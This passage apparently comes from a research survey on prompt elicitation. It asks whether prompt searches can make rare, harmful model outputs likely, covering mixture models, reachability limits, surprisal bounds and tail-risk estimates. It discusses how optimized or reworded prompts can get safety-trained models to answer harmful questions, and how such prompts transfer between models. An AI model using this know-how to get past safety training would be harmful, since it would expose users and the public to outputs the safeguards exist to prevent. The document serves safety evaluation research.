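If training removes the bad component entirely, α is zero, log 1/α is infinite, and the theorem guarantees nothing. If training only makes the behaviour very rare, α is still positive and the theorem gives a finite prompt length. The two cases are hard to tell apart. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that a model may express a persona very little under its default prompt and strongly when prompted for it, so good behaviour in the reference context is weak evidence of removal. A model that can copy might also reproduce text from the prompt that no component would otherwise write. Wenliang and colleagues mention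 the trivial case of a prompt that contains a film review and a statement that the writer will now repeat it.

Knowing that such a prompt exists also isn't enough for an attacker to find it. Wolf and colleagues produced their prompts by retraining a copy of the model, which requires its weights and many examples of the behaviour.

### Searching over components

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, use the mixture formula to do the search. Let U(Y) be the utility of an output Y, which is high for whatever behaviour the searcher wants to find. The aim is a prompt z with the highest expected utility, and under the mixture formula

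E[U(Y) | z] = Σₖ wₖ(z) · μₖ(z),

where μₖ(z) is the average utility of component k's outputs after z. In the simplest case, where the components are coins, μₖ doesn't depend on the prompt at all. The problem is then to find a prompt that puts as much weight as possible on the components with high utility.

Their method, Posterior Prefix Tuning, has four steps:

1. Let the model write 5,000 long sequences with no prompt. Each sequence approximates the output of one component, so its token frequencies reveal that component, for instance a coin's bias.
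2. Describe a candidate prompt by its token frequencies instead of its exact tokens, and compute how much weight each component would gain from prompts with those frequencies.
3. Adjust the frequencies to shift weight towards components with high utility, and repeat.
4. Round the result to an actual prompt.

In the two-coin example, let a be the share of heads in a prompt of m flips. The formula in step 2 multiplies the weight of the 70 percent coin by (0.3 + 0.4a)ᵐ and that of the 20 percent coin by (0.8 − 0.6a)ᵐ. If U rewards heads, step 3 raises a to 1, which gives the all-heads prompt. Steps 2 and 3 don't require running the model, so a searcher can reuse the 5,000 sequences for any number of utilities.

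Baker and colleagues compared the method with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that swaps tokens with the help of a gradient, much as Shin and colleagues did, and runs the model at every step. The tests used small transformers trained on binary sequences, prompts of 6 or 50 tokens, and outputs of four tokens. The results were mixed:

- On sequences where each token depends on the one before, Posterior Prefix Tuning was usually better at making the outputs match a target pattern. For a target that repeats the previous token 90 percent of the time, with prompts of 50 tokens, the outputs' average log-probability under the target was −0.53, against −1.72 for GCG. Higher is better.
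- Another task read the two tokens as opening and closing brackets and rewarded balanced outputs. On the same kind of sequences, one version of the method found the best six-token prompt in every run. With 50 tokens, GCG's prompts produced balanced outputs 61 percent of the time, while no version of Posterior Prefix Tuning exceeded about 2 percent.
- On plain coin flips, every method found an optimal or nearly optimal six-token prompt for matching a target. With 50 tokens, GCG was better at making the outputs contain a chosen share of heads.

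The experiments show that a search can work on the posterior directly, at least when the components are simple and the model was trained on a known mixture. Language models meet neither condition, and Baker and colleagues think real transformers fit the formula loosely at best.

### Do large models behave like mixtures?

The most direct evidence comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions in character, such as a narcissist or a psychopath, and then asked a new question. The probability of an in-character answer stayed low for the first examples, rose steeply and levelled off near its maximum. The two-coin predictor shows the same S-shaped curve, going from 0.1 to 34 to 99.6 percent. Predictions from a formula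 derived from Bayes' rule had a correlation of 0.98 with data held out from the fit.

In the coin example, each head adds the same amount to the log odds, but in Llama each example added less than the one before. The formula therefore has the log odds growing in proportion to a power of the number of examples, with an exponent below one. This weakens Wolf and colleagues' bound. If the exponent were one half, doubling log 1/α would require four times as many examples instead of twice as many. The steep middle of the curve still matters for safety, since a test with too few examples can show almost no change just before the behaviour becomes likely.

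The high correlation is limited evidence, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted four numbers to averages over many questions and, for the main tests, chose behaviours they expected the model to adopt within 128 examples. *Stories in Space* (2026) notes that such research has mostly used lists of examples, where learning is fairly steady, and proposes extending the Bayesian account to stories, where learning is less regular.

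In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested real language models on coin flips, where predictions can be compared exactly with Bayes' rule. Every model they tested favoured heads at first. Telling a base model, one without later training as an assistant, that a coin lands heads a certain percentage of the time made almost no difference, but showing it actual flips helped, and even three made a noticeable difference. Later predictions roughly followed Bayes' rule, with somewhat less weight on older flips.

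In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but small models often changed them too little. Large models often changed them too much, giving probabilities close to 0 or 1 when Bayes' rule gave a moderate answer. Changing too much is the worse error for the anchor, because the context then overrides the model's starting distribution more than the evidence justifies.

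Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of Bayes' rule that holds for any starting weights. After five heads, the two-coin predictor gives heads a 37 percent chance. If it generates another flip and predicts again, its prediction must still average 37 percent, because on average a predictor cannot learn from its own guesses. Falck and colleagues found that language models violate this rule and concluded that their learning from context is not Bayesian. This rules out the exact formula, but the threat to the anchoring argument requires only that some contexts greatly raise the probability of outputs that are rare in the reference context.

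This picture probably describes base models better than assistants. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) treat base models as well-calibrated mixtures of human personas and find that they predict people's responses more accurately than assistants told to play a role. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the model's outputs are pulled towards the Assistant's ordinary behaviour, but a suitable prompt may still bring out the other characters.

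The training that turns a base model into an assistant makes it respond less to examples. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared base models with their assistant versions on tasks where examples in the prompt show what kind of text should follow. The assistants' predictions were worse in 117 of 144 comparisons, tied in 25 and better in two. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that the loss grows as the training gets more intense.

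Wolf and colleagues' measurements suggest that training a model as an assistant doesn't strengthen the anchor against bad behaviour. They estimated β to be about five times higher for the chat version of Llama 2 than for its base model. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour less likely at the start, but also makes each bad sentence in a prompt stronger evidence that more bad behaviour will follow.

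## Which outputs can a prompt reach, and which can it not?

Prompts can bring out characters that an assistant's training pushed aside, but that doesn't mean they can bring out any text. The reachable set is every output that at least one permitted prompt makes the model produce. If the outputs people fear lay outside this set, the anchoring argument would still hold under a search over prompts, because no prompt would make those outputs common.

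Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took the idea of reachability from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. They fix a passage of text x and call an output y reachable if some prompt of at most k tokens, placed before x, makes the model continue x with y. The model always picks its top-ranked token, so each prompt leads to exactly one output. Typing y after x does not count as reaching it.

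### Single tokens

Bhargava and colleagues tested three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, on Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens. The output was a single token, and each prompt had at most ten tokens. They searched for a one-token prompt first and tried longer ones only when that failed, switching to GCG at four tokens.

| Target token | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in Wikipedia (5,000 passages) | at least 97% for every model |
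| The 75 tokens the model ranked likeliest (25 passages) | at least 85% for every model |
| Tokens drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% for Falcon-7b |

Some of a model's least likely tokens became its most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens that the search reached, original rank had almost no relation to prompt length. In Wolf and colleagues' theorem, rarer behaviours need longer prompts, though only slightly, so this result is even less favourable to the idea that a model's usual behaviour limits what prompts can make it output.

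The percentages are minimums, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt works. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for one input and one output, so no known method can decide it quickly in every case. The proof uses specially built networks, and searches on ordinary models often succeed, but a fast general test that certifies an output as unreachable is unlikely to exist.

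### Longer outputs

A test with one output token reveals little about whole answers. The top-ranked token may still be improbable, and each uncertain token lowers the probability of the full output. If a prompt gave every token of a 100-token output a 90 percent chance, sampling would produce the whole output about once in 38,000 tries. But one token can strongly influence the rest of an answer. A model that starts its answer to a dangerous request with "Yes" may well go on to comply.

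There are also far more long outputs than short prompts. With a vocabulary of 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, there are 2¹⁶⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 2³²⁰ outputs of twenty. Each prompt leads to one output under greedy decoding, so ten-token prompts reach at most one in 2¹⁶⁰ of the twenty-token outputs. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for sampling. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to tasks. If a family of tasks needs more information than language can convey to the model, the model cannot tell some of the tasks apart, and more training data or a larger model cannot remove the resulting errors.

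Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, extend the count to soft prompts. A soft prompt might seem to have unlimited capacity, because its numbers can take any value, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision. Suppose that each of the d numbers in a vector lies between −r and r and that the model cannot distinguish values closer than ε. It can then distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)ᵈᵐ soft prompts of m vectors. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ outputs of length n, so some outputs must be out of reach once

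n > m · d · log(1 + 2r/ε) / log V.

With invented values of d = 1,000, 1 + 2r/ε = 1,000 and V = 65,536, the limit is about 623 output tokens for each vector in the prompt. Each token past that limit divides the reachable share of outputs by V.

To test the formula, Meyer and colleagues gave models from four families (Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3) one to five trainable vectors. They trained the vectors to make a model reproduce a particular text, and counted only exact reproduction under greedy decoding as success. The models nearly always reproduced texts up to a certain length, but success dropped sharply for longer ones. For Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, this maximum length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. It was greater for passages from books than for random strings of tokens. The most refined version of the formula gave limits 4.6 to 10.8 times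 higher than the measured ones.

Greedy decoding reaches every output that sampling would produce more than half the time from the same prompt. Each token in such an output must have a probability above 50 percent given the tokens before it, so it is always the top-ranked choice. An output that greedy decoding cannot reach could still have a 10 percent chance under sampling, which is enough to matter if the output is one people fear.

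Meyer and colleagues also argue, under a stronger assumption about precision, that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can produce only finitely many outputs, even with prompts of any length. They tested this by training models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then giving them longer ones. Accuracy was close to 100 percent on short strings and collapsed beyond a length that varied by model. This is weak evidence, since a model trained only on short strings may fail on long ones for that reason alone.

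These counts give little support to the idea that a model's usual behaviour anchors its outputs. They rule out almost all strings, but nearly all of those are nonsense. A harmful output can be worded in a vast number of ways, and a search needs to reach only one. *GenCtrl* (2026) found that current language models and image generators are seldom controllable on simple tasks. But controllability is a demanding standard, because for every starting point and every output in a given set, some input must lead from one to the other, so a model can fail to meet it and still be easy to steer to one harmful answer.

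Another theorem by Yu and colleagues shows that when an output is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the average log-probability of the output's tokens. In a transformer, each new token draws on all the text before it, and the prompt makes up a shrinking share of that text. But a tiny average change can add up to a large total. For the predictor that starts with a weight of 0.001 on the 70 percent coin, a prompt of ten heads makes a typical run of 1,000 flips from that coin almost a thousand times more likely, though the average change is only 0.007 nats per flip. The prompt has its effect on the early flips, and after that the output itself keeps the predictor's weight on the 70 percent coin.

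Very long prompts have the opposite problem. Yu and colleagues show that when the prompt is far longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and the same last token. Such prompts are therefore bad at solving varied tasks, but this limitation would not matter to someone who wanted the same harmful output for every question.

### A ceiling from the components

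The mixture formula sets a different kind of limit when the prompt doesn't affect the components themselves, as with coins. The prompt can then only change their weights, so it cannot make an output more likely than it is under the component that gives it the highest probability. If the coins land heads 20 and 70 percent of the time, no prompt of any length can make ten heads in a row more likely than 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 percent.

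Selection can still add to what the prompt achieves. With the best prompt, 25 samples give a slightly better than even chance of seeing ten heads at least once. If c is the highest probability that any component gives to a set of outputs, then n samples under any one prompt produce a member of that set with probability at most nc. This is the bound from the anchoring argument with c in place of p.

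The highest probability a prompt can give an output depends on what the training data contained. Suppose that coins of every bias were equally common in training. After 90 heads, an ideal predictor gives ten more heads a probability of 91/101, about 90 percent, and longer runs of heads bring it arbitrarily close to 100 percent. But no prompt can give ten strictly alternating flips a probability above 1 in 1,024. That sequence has five heads, so the fair coin is the most likely to produce it, with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Even a long prompt of perfectly alternating flips can't raise this limit, because each coin's flips are independent of one another.

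If language models work roughly like this, the ceiling is much lower for some harmful outputs than for others. Plenty of people in the training data lie, insult and scheme, so the ceiling on such behaviour is high. Perhaps nobody in the data could write a correct design for a weapon that doesn't yet exist, in which case the ceiling on that output would be low. But no one can calculate c for a real model, and a capable model may combine skills that no single author had.

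### Tasks that only retraining could teach

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, ask when a prompt can make a predictor as good at a task as if it had known the task all along. They call this optimal prompting. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, a sufficient condition is that the target is a single task with some weight in the training mixture. A long enough prompt then moves practically all the weight to that task. They also identify two cases in which optimal prompting may fail:

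- The target is a mixture of several tasks. Evidence usually narrows the posterior, so a prompt that is long enough to change the weights tends to concentrate them on one task.
- The target includes a substantially new task, which needs behaviour unlike that of any component. Alternating flips are such a task for a predictor that knows only coins. A coin whose exact bias never came up in training is not, if the biases in training covered the whole range.

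The experiments tested this on small transformers and on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. Both learned from sequences of 100 flips by coins of every bias. The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors made both networks practically optimal at predicting this coin, and their predictions stayed good for 200 flips although the prompt was tuned on sequences of only 50.

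None of the 64 possible hard prompts of six flips did as well, because six flips limit what the ideal predictor can output. After six flips with h heads, it gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/8 for heads, so its prediction can be 12.5 percent or 25 percent but not 20. Its estimate of the bias is also still uncertain, so later flips shift its predictions too much. Soft prompts can put a network into internal states that no sequence of six tokens produces, and some of those states correspond to much stronger evidence than six flips can supply.

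The second target was a mixture in which each sequence comes from either a 20 percent coin or an 80 percent coin, with equal chances. A good predictor has to start with equal weight on both coins and shift quickly to one. Its probability of another head should be 68 percent after one head and 80 percent after ten. Without a prompt, the ideal predictor trained on all coins gives 67 and 92 percent. A prompt of three heads and three tails would lower the second figure to 78 percent, close to the target, but also lower the first to 56. No ordinary prompt gets both right, because the posterior over all possible biases always has a single peak and this task requires two.

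Soft prompts improved the predictions in this experiment but did not make them optimal, and using 25 vectors instead of six didn't help. Changing the weights did make them optimal. Retraining the whole network worked for both the transformer and the LSTM. Training a small set of add-on weights also worked for the transformer, as did two methods for the LSTM that changed only the layers where tokens enter or predictions leave.

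The obstacle is specific to the training mixture, since a predictor trained only on the target's two coins would need no prompt. Genewein and colleagues also show that prompts can occasionally widen the range of tasks a predictor considers. For example, if a predictor is almost certain that a coin is fair but allows a small chance that it always lands tails, a few tails in a row make the predictor less certain which kind of coin it is.

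For the anchor, the condition for success matters more than either kind of failure. Someone who searches for a feared behaviour usually wants one consistent behaviour, as often as possible. Prompting can achieve this if some component already behaves that way. Failure on mixtures would frustrate someone who wanted a model to produce two behaviours in specific proportions, but attackers would rarely want that.

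Genewein and colleagues then tried soft prompts on untrained networks. With a soft prompt of six vectors, an untrained transformer came close to optimal on both the mixture of two coins and coins of every bias, though its performance fell off quickly after 50 flips. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. An untrained network has learned no components, so a soft prompt that steers one is not reweighting any. The ceiling is therefore an unreliable guide to what soft prompts can do, even though they failed to get past it with the trained networks.

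### Which predictions are hard to produce

The coin experiments test whether a prompt can teach a whole way of predicting. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) study a narrower question in real language models, which is how close a prompt can bring the model's next-token distribution to a given target. They used GPT-2, Llama3.2-1B, Falcon-7B and Llama3-8B, mostly with prompts of five tokens or vectors, and measured the remaining distance as a KL divergence.

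The target's entropy, the average surprisal of a token drawn from it, mattered most. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and about 17 bits if 130,000 tokens are equally likely. Targets with very low or very high entropy were easy to reach, and those in between were the hardest. Randomly initialized models showed the same pattern, so training did not cause it. Wang and colleagues suspect the architecture or the formula that turns scores into probabilities. One known restriction is that a model calculates every token's score from the same list of numbers, which is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

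Most of these targets were random and unrelated to anything a person might write. A medium-entropy target was easier to reach if a few tokens held much of the probability, as they usually do in real text. Targets that came from a language model's own predictions were also easier, partly because some prompt had already produced them exactly. But targets taken from other models were easier too, as were targets in which Wang and colleagues had shuffled the probabilities among the tokens.

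Soft prompts brought outputs closer to their targets than hard prompts did, and they almost matched targets with low entropy. An output distribution that makes a feared token nearly certain is one of these easy targets. Bhargava and colleagues reached fewer than half of the tokens drawn from Falcon-7b's whole ranking, but their search used only real tokens, and a Wikipedia passage came between the prompt and the output.

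### Proofs that a prompt can do anything

Several theorems appear to contradict all these limits. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov and colleagues (2024) prove that a single attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, can approximate any continuous function if given the right prefix. A prefix here is a list of trained vectors that the method inserts into the network's attention layers as well as at the input. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the sequence's length.

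Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that prompting is Turing complete, which means that one fixed transformer, given the right prompt, can carry out any computation a computer can. Their prompts consist of ordinary tokens and encode a program for a simple two-tape machine, with instructions such as "write 1", "move right" and "if this cell holds 0, go to instruction k". The transformer writes out the program's steps in order and uses its earlier steps to work out what is on the tapes. The prompt cannot just list the answers, because it is finite and the program has to work on inputs of any length.

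A transformer like this has no anchor, because for any text, some program prints it, and so some prompt produces it. But Qiu and colleagues chose the weights to make the network run such programs. They also assume exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention that uses only the best-matching tokens. Petrov and colleagues' title mentions a pretrained transformer, but Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, point out that the earlier universality proofs all rely on particular weights, which training may never find or even come near. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) likewise builds a special transformer for its positive result, then identifies limits for weaker ones. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues' proof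 doesn't imply that training could find the right prefix in practice.

Hsu and Lai drop the assumption of special weights. They prove that soft prompts can make a network with one attention layer and random, untrained weights approximate any function in a broad class, roughly those without sudden jumps. Each vector in the prompt stores an input and the function's value at that input. Given a new input, attention averages the stored values, giving more weight to those whose inputs are similar to the new one. This is kernel regression, an old statistical method. The theorem fits well with Genewein and colleagues' success with untrained transformers.

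A closer approximation needs a longer prompt. For the smoothest functions that Hsu and Lai consider, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of vectors in the prompt and d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many vectors if d is 2, and a million times as many if d is 10. The vectors themselves also have to grow. The output is a single number, which is much simpler than a page of text.

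Yu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers with high probability using hard prompts of reasonable length (polynomial in the length of the answers). This doesn't contradict the universality proofs, because they use soft prompts or specially built networks, or limit the length of the answers. So whether prompts can reach every output depends on the weights and on what counts as a prompt. Trained language models fall somewhere between the specially built transformers and the coin predictors. They can follow many instructions that don't appear in their training data, and Genewein and colleagues cite work by Schuurmans and others arguing that they are universal in principle.

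### When the prompt contains the output

Copying, which Wenliang and colleagues mention as a trivial case, is a much simpler way to reach an output. A model that can copy has a mixture component whose output depends on the context. The ceiling is then the highest probability that any component assigns to the output after that particular prompt, which may be close to 100 percent if the prompt asks the model to copy that output. The text can be as strange as one likes if it is short enough for the model to copy reliably.

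Having a model repeat text from its prompt disproves the literal claim that atypical outputs stay rare, but it is a poor example of the danger behind that claim. If a prompt contains a working plan for a cyberattack, somebody or something had already found the plan, and the pull of the model's usual behaviour could not have restrained that earlier optimization. People who already have a harmful text gain little when a chatbot repeats it. The repetition matters more if the output has effects that the prompt alone would not, for instance if another program runs whatever code the model writes.

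The difference between copying an output and bringing it out is a matter of degree. A prompt might contain the whole plan, all but the last step, or only a list of the ideas behind it. The cramming tests by Meyer and colleagues show a similar range. They trained each soft prompt on the text that the model then had to produce. The soft prompt had to carry nearly all the information for a random string, but the model could supply some of a book passage from what it knew about English. That is probably why the passages could be longer than the random strings.

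A useful question about any prompt search is therefore how much of the output was already in the prompt, and where that part came from. If the search builds the prompt piece by piece, keeping each piece because it raises the score, then the search is composing the output and the model only copies it. The model's distribution then limits what the search can find only through the range of texts the model will copy.

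### Can a prompt replace fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new data or with a new reward. Whether some prompt can always make the original model behave like the fine-tuned one is an open question. If so, a search over prompts can in principle reach any behaviour that reinforcement learning can. Otherwise, a model with fixed weights keeps some protection that a retrained one may lose.

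Prompting could match fine-tuning in a weak or a strong sense. The weak version allows a different prompt for each output of the fine-tuned model. This is almost trivial if the prompt can contain the output for the model to copy, so the weak version is interesting only if the prompt must not reveal the output. The strong version requires a single prompt that works on every input. Genewein and colleagues' mixture of two coins is a small counterexample to the strong version, at least for the prompts they tried, because fine-tuning reached the optimum and those prompts didn't.

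There must be fine-tuned models that no 1,000-token prompt can imitate, because a prompt of that length from a vocabulary of 65,536 holds only 16,000 bits, while the weights of a large model hold billions. But most settings of the weights are useless, and the fine-tuned models that people make may need much less information to specify. Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts can match retraining on ordinary tasks if the model is large enough. Genewein and colleagues also cite experiments by Petrov, Torr and Bibi in which prefixes could bring out skills that a model already had, but could not teach it tasks that need new patterns of attention.

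In theory, a sufficiently general predictor would have no such gap. Genewein and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that gives some weight to every computable distribution. To get the mixture of two coins, one could prompt it with many separate runs of increasing length, each using one of the two coins at random. From these it could learn that the coin changes between runs, an idea that no component of the small networks contained. The same method works for any computable target, but the prompt may have to be very long, and its length grows with the accuracy and length of the desired output. It is unknown whether short prompts would be enough, even for this ideal predictor.

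## What kind of prompt does it take to make an unlikely output likely?

Asking a model to repeat a text makes that text likely, however strange it is, but the prompt then has to contain the strange text. A looser version of this constraint holds for every prompt made of tokens. A prompt that makes an unlikely output much likelier must itself be unlikely, and elementary probability determines how unlikely.

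### A limit from the chain rule

A text's surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability under the model. A token with probability 1/8 has 3 bits of surprisal, and a text's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

Let x be a prompt of k tokens with a surprisal of s bits, so the model would write x unprompted with probability 2⁻ˢ. Let S be a set of outputs, such as all answers that show a certain behaviour. Let b be the probability that, when the model writes unprompted, the text after its first k tokens belongs to S.

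1. By the chain rule, the model writes x and then a member of S with probability 2⁻ˢ · P(S | x).
2. Writing x is only one of the ways to arrive at S, so this product cannot exceed b.
3. Therefore P(S | x) ≤ 2ˢ · b.

Each bit of surprisal in the prompt can at most double the probability of the output. So the surprisal of the prompt plus the surprisal of the output after it is at least the output's surprisal in text that the model writes without a prompt.

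Suppose b is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

| Prompt | Surprisal | Highest possible probability of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary tokens at 3 bits each | 30 bits | 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion |
| Twenty ordinary tokens at 3 bits each | 60 bits | 1 |
| Four random tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 | about 68 bits | 1 |

If a model gave all 128,000 tokens the same probability, each would have a surprisal of about 17 bits. Real models favour plausible tokens, so a token picked at random has more than 17 bits on average. Four such tokens are enough to raise the ceiling on an output's probability to 1. This fits Bhargava and colleagues' finding that prompts of four tokens or fewer could make some of a model's least likely tokens its most likely.

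Three bits per token is a round number, and measured values can be higher. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), which tests ways of promoting products in AI search, reports perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits. Natural text had a perplexity of about 30, or 5 bits per token, and optimized strings had 1,000 to 2,000, or 10 to 11 bits. At these rates, an ordinary sentence of twelve tokens or a garbled, optimized string of six carries about 60 bits.

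The bound is only an upper limit, and a 60-bit prompt about gardening leaves most unlikely outputs as unlikely as before. A prompt achieves the full increase only if the model never reaches S after any other text of the same length. For the predictor that starts with a weight of 0.001 on the 70 percent coin, five heads have a surprisal of 11 bits, so as a prompt they can make ten further heads at most about 2,050 times likelier. That increase would raise the probability from 1 in 35,000 to 1 in 17, but the five heads actually raise it to 1 in 103.

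The baseline b is the output's probability when the model writes freely, whereas the anchoring argument uses its probability under the reference context. Suppose an output has a chance of 2⁻⁶⁰ after a company's standard instructions but 2⁻²⁵ when the model writes freely, because it turns up now and then in forum posts. A 25-bit prompt that replaces the instructions could then be enough to make the output likely. If the instructions stay in place and the searched prompt follows them, the same derivation works with every probability taken after the instructions. The baseline then becomes the chance of the output when the model writes both the user's message and the answer. This is closer to the probability under the reference context, but it is still an average over many messages, and the output may be far rarer after the particular message a tester tried.

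The chain rule thus gives a guarantee like Carey's, but it uses the model's probability for the prompt instead of a human's. This guarantee doesn't cover soft prompts, since the model assigns no probability to vectors that aren't tokens.

A prompt's surprisal also differs from how strange it looks. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found that perplexity is an unreliable measure of fluency, because it can be low for repetitive text and high for well-written text in an unusual style. A prompt that repeats one word a hundred times looks odd, but after the first few repetitions each further one adds little surprisal and so raises the ceiling very little, whereas a good line of poetry may raise it a great deal.

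### Drawing prompts at random

The simplest prompt search draws N prompts from a fixed distribution, tries them and keeps the one with the highest score. Let p(x) be the probability of a bad output after prompt x, and let p̄ be its average over the distribution. However the prompts are scored, the winner is one of the N, so its p(x) is at most the sum of all N values. The expected value of that sum is N · p̄, so the winner's expected probability of a bad output is at most N times the average.

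This bound has the same form as the factor-of-n bound on best-of-n, and it is much more reassuring than one that depends on the worst context a search might visit. If p̄ is one in a billion and the search tries 1,000 prompts, the winning prompt's expected probability of producing a bad output is at most one in a million. The chance that the winning prompt produces a bad output more than half the time is at most two in a million.

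The two bounds share a quantity when the model itself writes the random prompts, all k tokens long, because p̄ is then the baseline b. Drawing one particular 68-bit prompt this way would take about 3 × 10²⁰ draws on average. A gradient-guided search can find such a prompt with far fewer runs of the model because it doesn't draw at random. The random-prompt bound fails whenever a search uses earlier results to choose later prompts, as GCG and GEPA do. The surprisal bound still holds for these searches because it depends only on the prompt, not on how it was found.

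Even for random prompts, p̄ is hard to measure, because a few rare prompts can account for most of it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how the highest probability of a bad output grows with the number of prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions, then measured how likely each request was to produce a harmful reply. Among the riskiest requests, the surprisal of that reply fell roughly as a power of the number of requests.

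With invented numbers, suppose each tenfold increase in prompts halves the surprisal of the bad output after the riskiest one:

| Prompts tried | Surprisal of the bad output after the riskiest prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 bits | about 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 20 bits | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10 bits | about 10⁻³ |

A tester who tries 100 prompts will see an average probability of at most 10⁻¹². Multiplying that by 10,000 suggests that the best of 10,000 prompts gives the output a probability of at most 10⁻⁸, but the real figure is about 10⁻³. The bound is correct when it uses the true average, which is at least 10⁻⁷ because one prompt in 10,000 contributes that much by itself.

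Extrapolating the trend works better than multiplying the average. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so they don't cover attackers who adapt. Jones and colleagues also point out that optimizing a prompt can produce behaviour too rare to occur in practice.

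### Why a found prompt is worse than a lucky sample

Suppose one search finds a one-in-a-million bad output and another finds a prompt that always produces such outputs. The two searches may have been equally unlikely to succeed, but the prompt is much easier to reuse. Someone can copy the single output, but getting a similar one for a new task requires getting lucky again. The prompt keeps working, including on new tasks and for other people, and a company may build it into a product without noticing what it does.

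The bound on the winner's expected probability doesn't show this difference. An expected value of one in a million could mean that every search finds a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad output, or that one search in a million finds a prompt that always produces it. If each winning prompt runs a million times, both cases give one bad output per search on average. In the second case, though, nearly every search does no harm, and about one in a million leads to a million bad outputs. If a million people search separately, at least one of them will probably find the bad prompt and can pass it on.

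Prompts found by searching on one model can also work on others. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, optimized 100 garbled prompts on Vicuna, a small open model, to produce the same answers as 100 readable ones. They then gave the garbled prompts to other models, and GPT-4 rated how well the replies answered the readable originals. Gemini Pro's replies got the top rating for 75 of the 100 prompts, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and the requests were harmless, so these rates may not hold for current models or for behaviour that developers train against.

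### What ordinary rewording can do

A readable prompt can change the odds of an output enormously. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 harmful questions and had the model Grok-3 reword each one 25 times without any attempt at trickery. They then estimated how likely several safety-trained models were to answer harmfully.

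Direct sampling would have been too slow for the rarest outputs, so they sampled from a version of each model altered to be less safe, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. On the original wordings, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, though that is too few to check probabilities far below one in 10,000. The table gives the results for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The last column is the highest probability divided by 25, which is a lower bound on the average over the 25 rewordings.

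| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording | Increase | Average over rewordings, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% | 17.6 bits | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% | 21.0 bits | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% | 11.1 bits | 1.8% |

Under the original wording, Llama had about one chance in eight million of answering harmfully. Averaged over ordinary rewordings with the same meaning, the chance was at least one in 90, so the original wording was unusually safe. A developer who used it as the reference context would have thought harmful answers were extremely rare, when they were rare only after certain phrasings.

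The bound also allows a short question to produce an increase of 21 bits, since seven ordinary tokens at 3 bits each carry that much. It therefore gives no reason to expect a prompt with this effect to look suspicious.

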